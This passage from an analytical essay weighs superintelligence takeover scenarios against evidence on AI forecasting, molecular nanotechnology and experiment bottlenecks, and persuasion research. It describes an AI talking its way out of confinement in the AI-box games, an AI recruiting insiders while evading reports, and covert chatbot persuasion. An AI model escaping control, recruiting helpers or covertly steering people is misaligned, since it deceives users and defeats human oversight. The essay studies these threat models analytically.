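The forecasting site Metaculus gets around the problem of old human data by running new contests between bots and its best forecasters, whom it calls Pros. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the contest from early 2026. Ten Pros answered 99 questions, with three days for each, and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots couldn't see any of this. Metaculus chose its team of ten bots by their results on other questions, and compared the two teams' combined forecasts. For a question whose answer turns out to be yes, the bots' score is

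100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability),

so zero is a tie and a negative score means that the Pros did better.

In the second quarter of 2025, the bots averaged −20, meaning they typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did. In spring 2026 they averaged −1.25. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the newest average, −0.26, a gap with the Pros of about a quarter of one per cent that could easily be due to chance. People still took the top four places in the individual ranking, but only six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

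This is better evidence of parity than ForecastBench provides, because the humans worked as a team and at the same time as the bots. But the questions were all short-term, so the result is weak evidence about forecasts for the next decade.

Alexander writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI now equals or beats the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, but that experts still think it is worse than superforecasters at conditional ones. A traditional question asks whether a party will win an election, and a conditional one asks how likely a stock market crash would be if that party won. An agent choosing between plans needs conditional forecasts, because it has to know what each plan would lead to. Both human and AI forecasters also keep underestimating progress in AI. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set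 of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, and it had solved one by November.

### A floor or a plateau

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction would lead us to expect parity, but we would also see parity for a while if AI were on its way to surpassing humans. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply to their essay, counts the forecasting prediction among those that the evidence has refuted or soon will. That is premature, since no contest has yet shown AI to be clearly better than a good human team. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) treats the prediction as a test case. If AI stops improving at the level of the best humans, there may be something special about that level, and if it keeps improving, we should expect it to surpass humans in other skills too. Scott Alexander, who wrote the article, expects to have a good idea of the answer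 within a year and a decisive answer within two.

A halt in progress wouldn't prove that forecasters had reached the lowest possible error. Models are trained on human writing and often given market prices set by people, so they might stall near the human level because they had no better forecasts to imitate. To tell the difference, we can look for signs that some of the remaining error is avoidable.

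Two perfect reasoners with the same evidence would give the same probabilities, so they would make the same errors. *TimeSeek* (2026) compared ten models with prediction markets and found correlations of only 0.19 to 0.41 between the sizes of the models' errors and the market's. Either the models and the traders had different evidence, or at least one group used it badly. The models did best relative to the market when its price was near 50%, and worst when traders were nearly certain.

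Combining forecasts tests more directly whether a forecaster has reached the floor, the lowest error the evidence allows. If a market price already made perfect use of all the evidence, mixing in another forecast could not improve it. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) describes a system called AIA Forecaster that was less accurate than prices from busy prediction markets. Combining the two gave more accurate forecasts than the prices alone, so the prices were not at the floor. General-purpose models may have less to add. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) found that their contribution stayed near zero from 2024 to 2026 even as the models grew. Superforecasters added much more on the same questions in the one round with public human data, so the models had not reached the floor at that time either.

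Nobody has shown that the best human teams can still improve much. We can find out by giving machines more time, more data and better tools, and seeing whether their errors keep shrinking after they pass those teams. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, expects that they will. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he points out that some of the bots' flaws, such as trouble reading certain web pages, look easy to fix. The bots can also do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

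In a computer game, researchers could measure how much forecasting error is unavoidable. The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations, to study conditional forecasts, because researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play on many times. If a war breaks out in 70 of 100 replays from the same position, its chance is about 70%, and no forecaster who knows only the position can expect a Brier score much below 0.21. Researchers can't replay real events such as elections, so they have to estimate the unavoidable error from forecasters' errors.

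A small forecasting advantage over people could still be valuable if the machine can use it often. Someone who wins 55% of even-money bets has an expected Brier score of 0.2475, barely better than the 0.25 for guessing, but is about 99.9% likely to be ahead after a thousand independent bets. A start-up founder told Alexander that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. The founder didn't expect to repeat this, because the AI had already taken most of the easy profits. An attempt to seize power is more like a single bet, where a 55% chance is little better than 50%.

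## Inventing technologies that humans cannot imagine

An AI that forecasts no better than people could still be far more powerful than they are if it could invent things they can't. Bostrom expected the first superintelligence to develop technologies that nobody has yet thought of. This has some historical basis, since a scientist in 1850 could hardly have imagined the transistor. But we can't assess an invention that nobody has thought of, so most of the debate is about technologies that people have described but can't yet build.

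Any such technology raises three separate questions: whether the laws of physics allow it, whether an AI could design it, and whether the AI could do so quickly and with few failed attempts. Fusion power shows that a technology can be physically possible and still take decades to develop. The Sun runs on fusion, and engineers have been drawing up reactor designs since the 1950s, but they are still trying to build a power station that works.

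A scenario in which a machine takes over before anyone can react depends on all three claims. The usual example is molecular nanotechnology, which builds things by placing individual molecules exactly where the designer wants them.

### Drexler's factories

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed molecular nanotechnology in the 1980s. Chemists usually make molecules by mixing ingredients and letting them collide at random. Drexler wanted tiny machines to carry reactive molecules to chosen positions and press them together, a process called mechanosynthesis. Enough of these machines would form a nanofactory. The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* describes one that might fit on a desk, take in electricity and a simple gas such as propane, and make diamond-like objects with every atom in its proper place, possibly including another nanofactory.

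Such a factory would be fast because its parts would be small. A robot arm a million times shorter than an ordinary one, with its tip moving at the same speed, completes each stroke in a millionth of the time. In *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler calculated what machines like this could do. The replicating factories he described would double in number about every hour.

Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, thought molecular assemblers were impossible. He argued in 2001 that a machine would need many tiny "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction, that the fingers would be too fat to fit, and that the atoms would stick to them. He and Drexler debated the question in four letters, which *Chemical & Engineering News* published as *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003).

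Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers. The atoms in a molecule are bonded to one another, so a machine only has to position the molecule, and living cells already do precise chemistry without fingers, using enzymes and ribosomes. Smalley objected that enzymes work only in water, and that water-based chemistry can't make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes either. Conveyors would replace the water, bringing the right molecules together and preventing most unwanted reactions by keeping the others apart.

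Smalley agreed that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one, because "Chemistry, like love, is more subtle than that." Drexler had said that an engineer could then choose different molecules or a different product. Smalley suspected that very few reactions would work reliably.

Smalley's argument about fingers failed because it addressed a design that Drexler hadn't proposed. His argument about the short list was much better, and nobody could answer it by letter, because the answer depends on which reactions work. The US National Research Council reviewed the subject in 2006. According to the Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, the council found that simple devices could assemble themselves, that nobody had demonstrated this for complex ones, and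 that the reliability of such systems was very difficult to predict. Drexler, who co-founded the institute, told Open Philanthropy (2014), an American grant-making organisation, that the review had found no fundamental problems with his book, and both accounts can be true. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) found little consensus on whether the technology was feasible, how to develop it or when it might arrive.

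### Starting from proteins

In 2008 Yudkowsky suggested how an AI might get started without a nanofactory. It would work out how proteins fold, design some that assemble themselves into a simple machine, and order them from laboratories that make molecules for customers. Each machine would then build a better one, until the AI had the kind Drexler described. Yudkowsky imagined the first steps might take about a week. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins almost as accurately as laboratories can measure them, though critics had doubted that an AI could predict how proteins fold. Designing a set of proteins that work together as a machine is a harder problem.

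Yudkowsky and Soares now rely more on an analogy with biology. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online companion to their book, points out that algae are microscopic solar-powered factories that can copy themselves in less than a day. Inside them, ribosomes build whatever protein their genetic instructions specify. The existence of algae shows that tiny self-copying factories are possible.

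They also argue that an engineer could do much better than evolution, which is limited to small changes that are each useful on their own. Suppose an improvement needs five genes, and each is present in a tenth of the population. Only one organism in 100,000 will have all five, so natural selection can rarely act on the combination. An engineer can put in all five at once. Evolution has also built mostly with proteins, which keep their folded shape through forces at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond. In 1998 the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas designed an artificial red blood cell on paper, essentially a tiny diamond pressure tank. He calculated that it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as a natural cell of the same volume.

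Yudkowsky and Soares can use the analogy to answer Smalley's point about water. Proteins can make things that aren't protein, such as the mineral in bone and the tough polymer in wood. Machines that start out in water might therefore build harder tools, which could build even harder ones.

But algae show only that factories made of soft materials can copy themselves in water when they have enough minerals, not that a diamond factory could copy itself in open air. *Grey goo is unlikely* lists several obstacles for microscopic machines meant to outdo living cells. Heat spreads too quickly at that scale for a machine to melt material at one point, as most 3D printers do. Iron shortages often limit algae growth, and a machine that needed rarer elements would have more trouble finding them.

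Yudkowsky and Soares accept that Freitas's exact design might not work, but reply that a thousand designs can fail as long as one succeeds, as happened with aeroplanes. That's a good reason to doubt anyone who says such a machine will never work, but it doesn't show how long an AI would take to get through the thousand failures. The more things a machine has to do at once, the more failures there are likely to be.

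### The diamond experiments

A few researchers tried to build Drexler's machines. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), by the physicist titotal, describes their efforts. Freitas and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle led a project that began in the early 2000s. They planned to achieve large-scale molecular assembly by 2023 and to sell nanofactories by 2030.

Their first step was to place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. A tool has to bond chemically with the pair to hold it, and the bond then has to break at the right moment. titotal compares this to laying bricks by gluing your hand to each brick and ripping it away once the brick is stuck to the wall. In an early computer simulation, a tool with a germanium tip pulled the atoms back off the surface in four out of five attempts, and one with a silicon tip did so every time. In a later, more detailed simulation, the germanium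 tip always worked, which titotal finds hard to believe.

An experiment could have settled the matter, but only one experimental team joined the project, led by Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who had earlier written a detailed critique of Drexler's ideas. The team gave up on diamond after ten months. The atoms on its surface are so hard to image that apparently only one group had ever managed it, and without images the team couldn't have told whether it had succeeded. It moved to silicon and made a tiny mechanical switch. titotal could find hardly any work on diamond mechanosynthesis after 2013.

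titotal guesses that at the current pace Drexler's kind of nanotechnology is at least 60 years away, if it is possible at all. Moriarty told Open Philanthropy in 2014 that it was probably feasible in principle for a fairly narrow range of materials. He thought that, optimistically, researchers might be able to build small objects atom by atom in about 30 years, and that advanced forms were extremely unlikely before then. Enthusiasts have done badly at predicting the date. Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, expected it to be helping to overcome poverty and disease by the 2020s.

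One team's ten months of work is weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do with thousands of laboratories under much better direction. An AI that had read the literature on microscopes would probably have known about the imaging problem and started with silicon, but it couldn't have read about problems that nobody had run into yet.

### Can a machine calculate instead of testing?

Physicists already know the laws that govern atoms and electrons, so an AI might hope to skip the laboratory and calculate what a new machine would do. The difficulty is the cost. Electrons all affect one another, so an exact description needs a separate number for every arrangement of all of them. If we divide each dimension of space into just ten steps, one electron has 10³ possible positions, and N electrons have

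(10³)^N = 10^(3N)

possible arrangements. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the smallest unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them. That gives 10^84 arrangements, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a useful machine part would have hundreds or thousands of electrons.

Physicists therefore use approximations. For a popular one, the time needed grows roughly as N³, and for a more accurate one roughly as N⁴. Suppose that a calculation on 100 electrons takes one minute with the cheaper method and 100 minutes with the better one. Larger calculations then take this long:

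| Electrons | Cheaper method (N³) | Better method (N⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

A computer a million times faster would cut the 19,000 years to a week, but a calculation for 100,000 electrons would still take it about 190 years. Even the better method is an approximation and can be wrong.

Even so, an AI might not need to test everything. Protein folding had also looked hopeless by brute force, but AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without simulating their electrons. However, it learned from about 170,000 structures that experimenters had measured over several decades. No such collection exists for diamond tools, so somebody would have to produce one or find a method that didn't need it.

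A designer can also stick to parts that are easy to predict. Drexler did this in *Nanosystems*, where he described computers made of sliding rods because in 1992 he could analyse them more easily than electronic ones. Engineers calculate how a bridge will behave without following each atom, and they make it stronger than their calculations require. An AI could probably get further than people with this approach. Yudkowsky and Soares's "best guess" is that designing nanotechnology mostly requires thinking and that testing wouldn't take very long, but titotal expects slow experiments to delay even a very advanced AI.

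### Three years of waiting

Suppose a project takes people ten years, of which they spend seven thinking and three waiting for the results of experiments. An AI that thinks 10,000 times faster gets through the seven years of thought in about six hours. It still has to wait three years. If w is the share of the time spent waiting and s is how many times faster the AI thinks, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

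1 / (w + (1 − w) / s).

With w at 0.3, this can never exceed 3.3, however fast the AI thinks.

*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, also from the companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, accepts this arithmetic but argues that a very fast thinker would notice it was spending nearly all its time waiting and would look for ways to wait less.

For example, suppose the three years consist of twelve three-month tests. If no test depends on the result of another, the AI can run them all at once and finish in three months. If each yes-or-no result determines which test comes next, the AI can run the follow-up tests for both answers without waiting for the result. It can then complete three rounds at once by running 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 tests. Four such batches cover all twelve rounds in a year, using 28 tests. Running all twelve rounds at once would require 4,095 tests.

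Tests with more possible outcomes would also help. Twelve yes-or-no answers can pick out one design from 4,096, but if each test had eight possible outcomes, four rounds would be enough, because 8⁴ = 4,096. The AI could finish in six months with 18 tests by running two of these rounds at a time.

The work can't take less than three months, however cleverly it is scheduled, unless the AI finds a quicker test. The calculation also assumes that the AI can list every possible outcome in advance. In titotal's experience, a lot of laboratory work goes into finding out why the last experiment failed, for example because a colleague contaminated the samples. Running thousands of tests at once also takes a lot of equipment, and an AI developing nanotechnology can't yet use nanotechnology to do it. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes an economy that grows first through human workers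 directed by AI, then through robot factories, and only then through nanotechnology.

The companion gives two historical examples of people getting round slow experiments. One is the Human Genome Project, which was meant to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, with most of the genome mapped in the last two years by improved methods. This shows that people can speed up the slow step, but the project still took thirteen years. Reading a genome is also unusually easy to divide up, because many machines can read different pieces at the same time, whereas a ten-year drug trial can't be shortened by splitting the ten years among more patients.

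Their other example is Einstein. They say that general relativity waited eight years for a test on new data, the 1919 eclipse, and that the wait delayed nobody because the theory already explained Mercury's orbit. But Einstein hadn't finished the theory in 1911, eight years before the eclipse. That year he predicted that the Sun would bend starlight by 0.83 arcseconds, about half the correct figure. Rain spoiled an attempt to check this in 1912, and the outbreak of war spoiled another in 1914. A good measurement would have shown that he was wrong. He completed the theory in November 1915 and arrived at the right answer, 1.75 arcseconds, without any new data.

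The real history supports Yudkowsky and Soares in one respect, because Einstein corrected his mistake by thinking harder about evidence he already had. It also shows that a great physicist's best calculation could be wrong by a factor of about two, and that a test would have revealed the error sooner. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a more capable civilisation could have tested the theory in under a day by comparing clocks on satellites, but it would have needed the satellites first.

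The comparison of software with space probes is more persuasive. Programmers try things out constantly because a failed test has almost no consequences. Engineers can't do that with a probe to Mars, so they think much harder before the launch, and the probe often works the first time. But they also test its parts on the ground for years, and NASA still lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one team had used imperial units and another had used metric.

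### Amodei's limiting factors

How much faster would science go overall? Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, tried to estimate this in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagined millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, each working ten to a hundred times faster than a person. An air force that is short of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and in the same way, he argued, more intelligence helps little when something else is in short supply. He listed five things that could be:

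- Speed of the outside world: cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- Data: particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Predictability: in a chaotic system, even a very powerful AI could see only slightly further ahead than people can.
- Human consent: laws, clinical trials and people's habits all slow down change.
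- Physical law: nothing travels faster than light, and computing takes energy.

Amodei expects an AI to eventually find ways round most of these obstacles, for instance by developing cell tests that replace animal tests. He predicts that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in a single year, because too many things would have to work first time. He is more open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, because many projects can run at once.

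His main evidence is that a few discoveries drive most progress in biology, and that people could often have made them sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. But some of those years were spent collecting data, because biologists worked out what CRISPR was for only after they had sequenced enough viruses to find matching stretches of DNA.

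*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a similar estimate of a century's progress in a decade, faster in mathematics and computer science and slower in drug development and particle physics. Others expect more. In *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, one reader asks how anyone can be confident that there is no way round most of these bottlenecks. Nobody can be, but there may still be no way round them. I think Amodei's numbers, which he himself calls guesses, are reasonable.

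### One technology at a time

We can't predict when a particular invention would arrive from a general estimate for "science". The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra expects near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology a year or two after AIs begin to invent things much faster than people. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that people have thought hard about how good AIs might become and very little about how hard such technologies are to build. It proposes that researchers choose one technology, define it precisely, state their assumptions about the AI (how many copies there are, how fast they think, which machines they control), and estimate how long the work would take.

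This adds explicit assumptions about AI to an older practice, exploratory engineering, which uses known physics to work out whether a technology that nobody can yet build is possible. Exploratory engineering has had some successes. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that rockets burning liquid fuel could reach space, 41 years before one did. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke described a network of communications satellites about 19 years before one existed. Epoch AI, which gives these examples, admits that it picked ones that suit its case. *Nanosystems* belongs to the same tradition, and after 34 years we still don't know whether it was right.

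Epoch AI's most striking example is Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg's study of probes that copy themselves. They combined a probe design from the 1980s with a procedure for taking planets apart, and argued that within decades humanity could launch a project to settle every galaxy that can still be reached. Their calculation shows that there is enough energy and material, but it can't show that anyone can build a machine that works unattended for millions of years and then makes a perfect copy of itself.

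Damon Binder, a physicist who works for a philanthropic funder, has made the only public calculation that Epoch AI knows of with assumptions about AI built in. In *The AI industrial explosion, part 4*, he asks how quickly an economy with unlimited robot labour could expand its supply of solar power. The crucial quantity is the energy payback time, which is how long a solar panel and its share of cables and batteries take to produce the energy that went into making them. If that is T days, and all the energy goes into making more panels, then

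doubling time ≥ T × ln 2 ≈ 0.7 T.

Today's solar panels are heavy because they have to last for decades, and they take about a year to generate the energy used to make them. He designs a panel that only has to last a year, a thin plastic film that robots roll out over the ground and staple down. Including batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, the system generates the energy used to make it in about ten days, which would allow it to double in a week. When he includes the factories and the time they take to build, the figure rises to about 16 days. Across all his designs, it stays between about ten days and a month, even with long transport delays.

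Energy would limit the growth of an automated economy, and Binder (2026) thinks that robots and computer chips, which have much longer supply chains, might limit it further. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses standard data on American industry to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. A note introducing Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder adds that his analyses show such growth is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

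Binder deliberately leaves out nanotechnology. A superintelligence might therefore transform the physical world very quickly using plastic film, robots and a few technologies that already work in the laboratory, without inventing anything that people can't imagine.

Some people object that we can't estimate what a superintelligence could build because we can't think as it does. Epoch AI replies that we can estimate what a billion AIs as good as human experts could build. If they could develop nanotechnology within a few years, then so could a billion smarter ones. This argument only sets a minimum, because smarter AIs might develop technologies that a billion expert-level AIs couldn't.

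### What AI has invented so far

AI has gone furthest in mathematics, which doesn't require waiting for experiments. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. According to the news site Retraction Watch, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

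Later that month OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, makes mathematical sense in four dimensions. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the problem that the machine in Yudkowsky's 2001 story took apart the solar system to solve, followed in November. The October and November results on algorithms, such as the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, are similar achievements. Although these problems had gone unsolved for decades, humans had posed them, so none of the results is yet an example of an AI thinking of something that humans couldn't have conceived.

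Outside mathematics, computers have produced designs that worked before anyone understood them. In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used simulated evolution to design a circuit that could tell a low tone from a high one. He tested well over a hundred thousand versions on a real chip, keeping and recombining the best. The resulting circuit used a few dozen components. Some had no wired connection to the output, yet the circuit got worse when he disabled them. It apparently relied on quirks of that chip, since it worked less well on another part of it. In 2024 engineers at Princeton reported that an AI had designed wireless chips with strange, random-looking patterns. The chips performed well, though the engineers couldn't fully explain why. Other designs from the same system failed. In both cases people learned which designs worked by building and measuring them.

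Measurements in medicine can take years. Rentosertib is a drug for lung scarring that Insilico Medicine found with AI. The company started the project in 2019 and chose a molecule about 18 months later, which is fast. It dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large trial that normally precedes approval, on September 9, 2026. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well. The whole project would then take about eleven years, and an AI that found the drug instantly would have saved only a year and a half. Some of the remaining time went on raising money, finding patients and getting permission, which better organisation could shorten, but doctors would still have to wait to see whether the patients' lungs get worse.

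### Could people understand the results?

So far, people have been able to follow the AI proofs that they have examined closely. A committee of five outside experts accepted the Yang–Mills proof within about a month, but complained that it didn't properly credit the human work it relied on. Researchers also soon simplified the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The number of proofs is a bigger problem than their strangeness. If a specialist needed a month to understand each of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, the whole set would take 60 years. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check. Such a check can confirm that a theorem is true, but it may not help people see why.

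The British physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, argued in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand any explanation. His argument starts from Turing's discovery that one general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch holds that a human brain is a computer of this kind. An AI could then have only two basic advantages over us, speed and memory, and we can add to our own with paper and computers. On this view, Vinge's comparison with a dog's mind fails because people, unlike dogs, can create explanations.

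An obvious objection is that running a program isn't the same as understanding it. You could carry out every step of Stockfish's calculations by hand and still have no idea why it sacrificed its queen. Deutsch could reply that understanding is also something the brain computes, so we could run that program too. This might be true, but nobody knows what that program is, so we can't check whether our version lacks anything a better mind would have.

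Even if Deutsch is right, an explanation might take far too long to learn. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, runs to more than 10,000 pages by about a hundred mathematicians. The few people who know it well have spent years writing a shorter version because they fear the knowledge will die with them. An AI could produce an argument a thousand times longer in an afternoon. Deutsch's claim is about what people could understand eventually, but an engineer who has to decide by Friday whether to switch on an AI's invention needs to understand it, or at least to have tested it, by then.

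## Influence over people and institutions

The engineer's deadline also gives the AI a chance to persuade her to switch the invention on. Getting people to do what it wants is one of the six superpowers Bostrom lists. Most takeover stories need this ability, if only to have someone carry out a laboratory step or leave a door unlocked.

Persuading one engineer is much easier than persuading a country, and both are different from outmanoeuvring a government that resists, or running an economy for years afterwards. There is now good experimental evidence about persuasion, but people mostly argue about the other abilities from theory and history.

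### Talking one person round

In 2002 Yudkowsky set out to show that a confined AI might be able to talk its way out through a text channel alone. He played the AI, and volunteers who felt sure they would refuse to release it played the guard. The first two let him out. He later played three more games for higher stakes, winning one and losing two. The results suggest that a clever person can sometimes persuade a confident one, but it's hard to learn much more from five games whose conversations he has never published.

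In a controlled experiment, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, 900 people debated topics such as school uniforms for about ten minutes against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, politics and a few other facts. With these facts, GPT-4 had 81% higher odds than a human of moving someone towards its side. This means that when the two were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive about 64% of the time.

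Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, reported a calculation error in this result. The difference between GPT-4 with personal data and GPT-4 without it could be due to chance, so the result is no longer clear evidence that personal data makes an AI more persuasive.

Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, has led several larger experiments. In the biggest, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults chat with one of 19 language models, which together covered 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after. The average persuasive set-up moved them by 9.4 points more than a control group, in about nine minutes. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed 36% to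 42% of the original effect. Some changes to the AI helped much more than others:

- Tenfold more computing power in training added about 1.6 points.
- A second model that picked the most promising of at least twelve draft replies added 2.3 points for open models. It made a small model that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.
- Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6.
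- Personal data added 0.4 points.

When the researchers combined the best options, they estimated that opinions would shift by 16 points, or 26 among people who had disagreed at the start. Nearly 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% otherwise. Lying didn't seem to make the models more persuasive, since another model was no more persuasive when told to make things up. The number of claims mattered most, and a model that has to produce 25 in a few minutes may run out of accurate ones.

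### Beating the champions

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then tested AI against people who persuade professionally or competitively. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI was more persuasive, even though the debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

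| Persuader | Shift in opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

Coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This narrowed the gap between them and the AI but did not close it. The debaters were held back by their speed, taking about a minute and a half to type 54 words while the AI produced nearly 300 almost instantly. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it only tied with coached debaters. So the AI won by supplying far more information, and there was no sign of the uncanny insight into human weakness that the scenarios describe.

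Most of the effect also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect.

### Is there a low ceiling?

Making a model larger soon adds little to how persuasive its single written messages are. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) tested messages from 24 models on 25,982 people. The best models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. Their small advantage seemed to come from staying coherent and on topic, so a model that already does this every time can't become more persuasive that way.

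Conversation leaves more room for improvement, but gains from size alone are slow there too. At 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, going from 10 points to 50 would take 25 such increases. That calculation is only a rough illustration, because later training also matters. It made a 3.5-point difference between two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size, while a hundredfold increase in computing power would add only 3.2 points.

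The debaters' defeat is evidence against a general limit on AI persuasion at the level of a skilled human, at least in text. But it hardly tests Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about getting people to act against their own interests, because people lose nothing by moving a slider on a survey.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured what people did after talking with an AI. A chat of about seven minutes made them 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. Opinions shifted mainly among people who had disagreed, whereas the extra signatures came mainly from people who already agreed but needed prompting to sign. The AI also raised donations to Save the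 Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

Giving a signature or a few pence is a much smaller act than betraying an employer. People do betray employers, for money or out of fear, but no ethics committee would let researchers test an AI that could bribe and blackmail people. The experiments therefore don't show what a machine could get someone to do when the stakes were high.

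An AI might not need to persuade a typical person, either. Suppose that one employee in a hundred would agree to help it, and that it can approach 500 independently. The chance that at least one agrees is

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99.3%.

But some of those who refuse will report the approach. If 5% do, and one report is enough to stop the AI, its chance of finding a helper first is only about one in six. Warning people in advance would lower that chance further. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) found that a short notice that chatbots can be told to persuade cut the change in people's views by about half.

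### Millions at once

Small effects could matter if an AI talks to millions of people. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment on the 2024 American presidential election in which chatbots moved support for a candidate by 2 to 3 points out of 100. About a third of that shift remained after a month. Political advertising typically shifts votes by less than one percentage point.

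The people in these studies had agreed to have the conversation, usually for pay. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary life. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for tasks they chose themselves. For one group, the researchers secretly told the chatbot to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.

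After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had seen the topic mentioned, so the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to the platform. Even then, 40% never saw it. Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), while a single open attempt moved it by 0.36. In a vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the stealth effect would mean a swing of about 1 percentage point, which could be chance, compared with 21 points for the open attempt. People in the stealth group also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less keen to keep using it.

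This supports Felix Simon's argument in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* that AI isn't close to swinging elections by mass persuasion. But the researchers had told their chatbot to be restrained, and it couldn't choose what else people read. A LessWrong post, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, describes a scenario in which AIs influence both how people think and the information they see. Such an AI could mislead people without lying, by highlighting some evidence and ignoring the rest. Nobody has tested this on people who have relied on one AI adviser for years.

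### Opponents who respond

Societies are harder to steer than to predict because people, unlike the weather, react to forecasts. This is the main objection to the idea of total control in Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The review argues that markets and societies already predict and steer, so an AI would have to compete with many other players rather than solve a fixed problem. If it quietly bought up copper, for instance, the price would rise, mines would expand, and somebody would ask who was buying.

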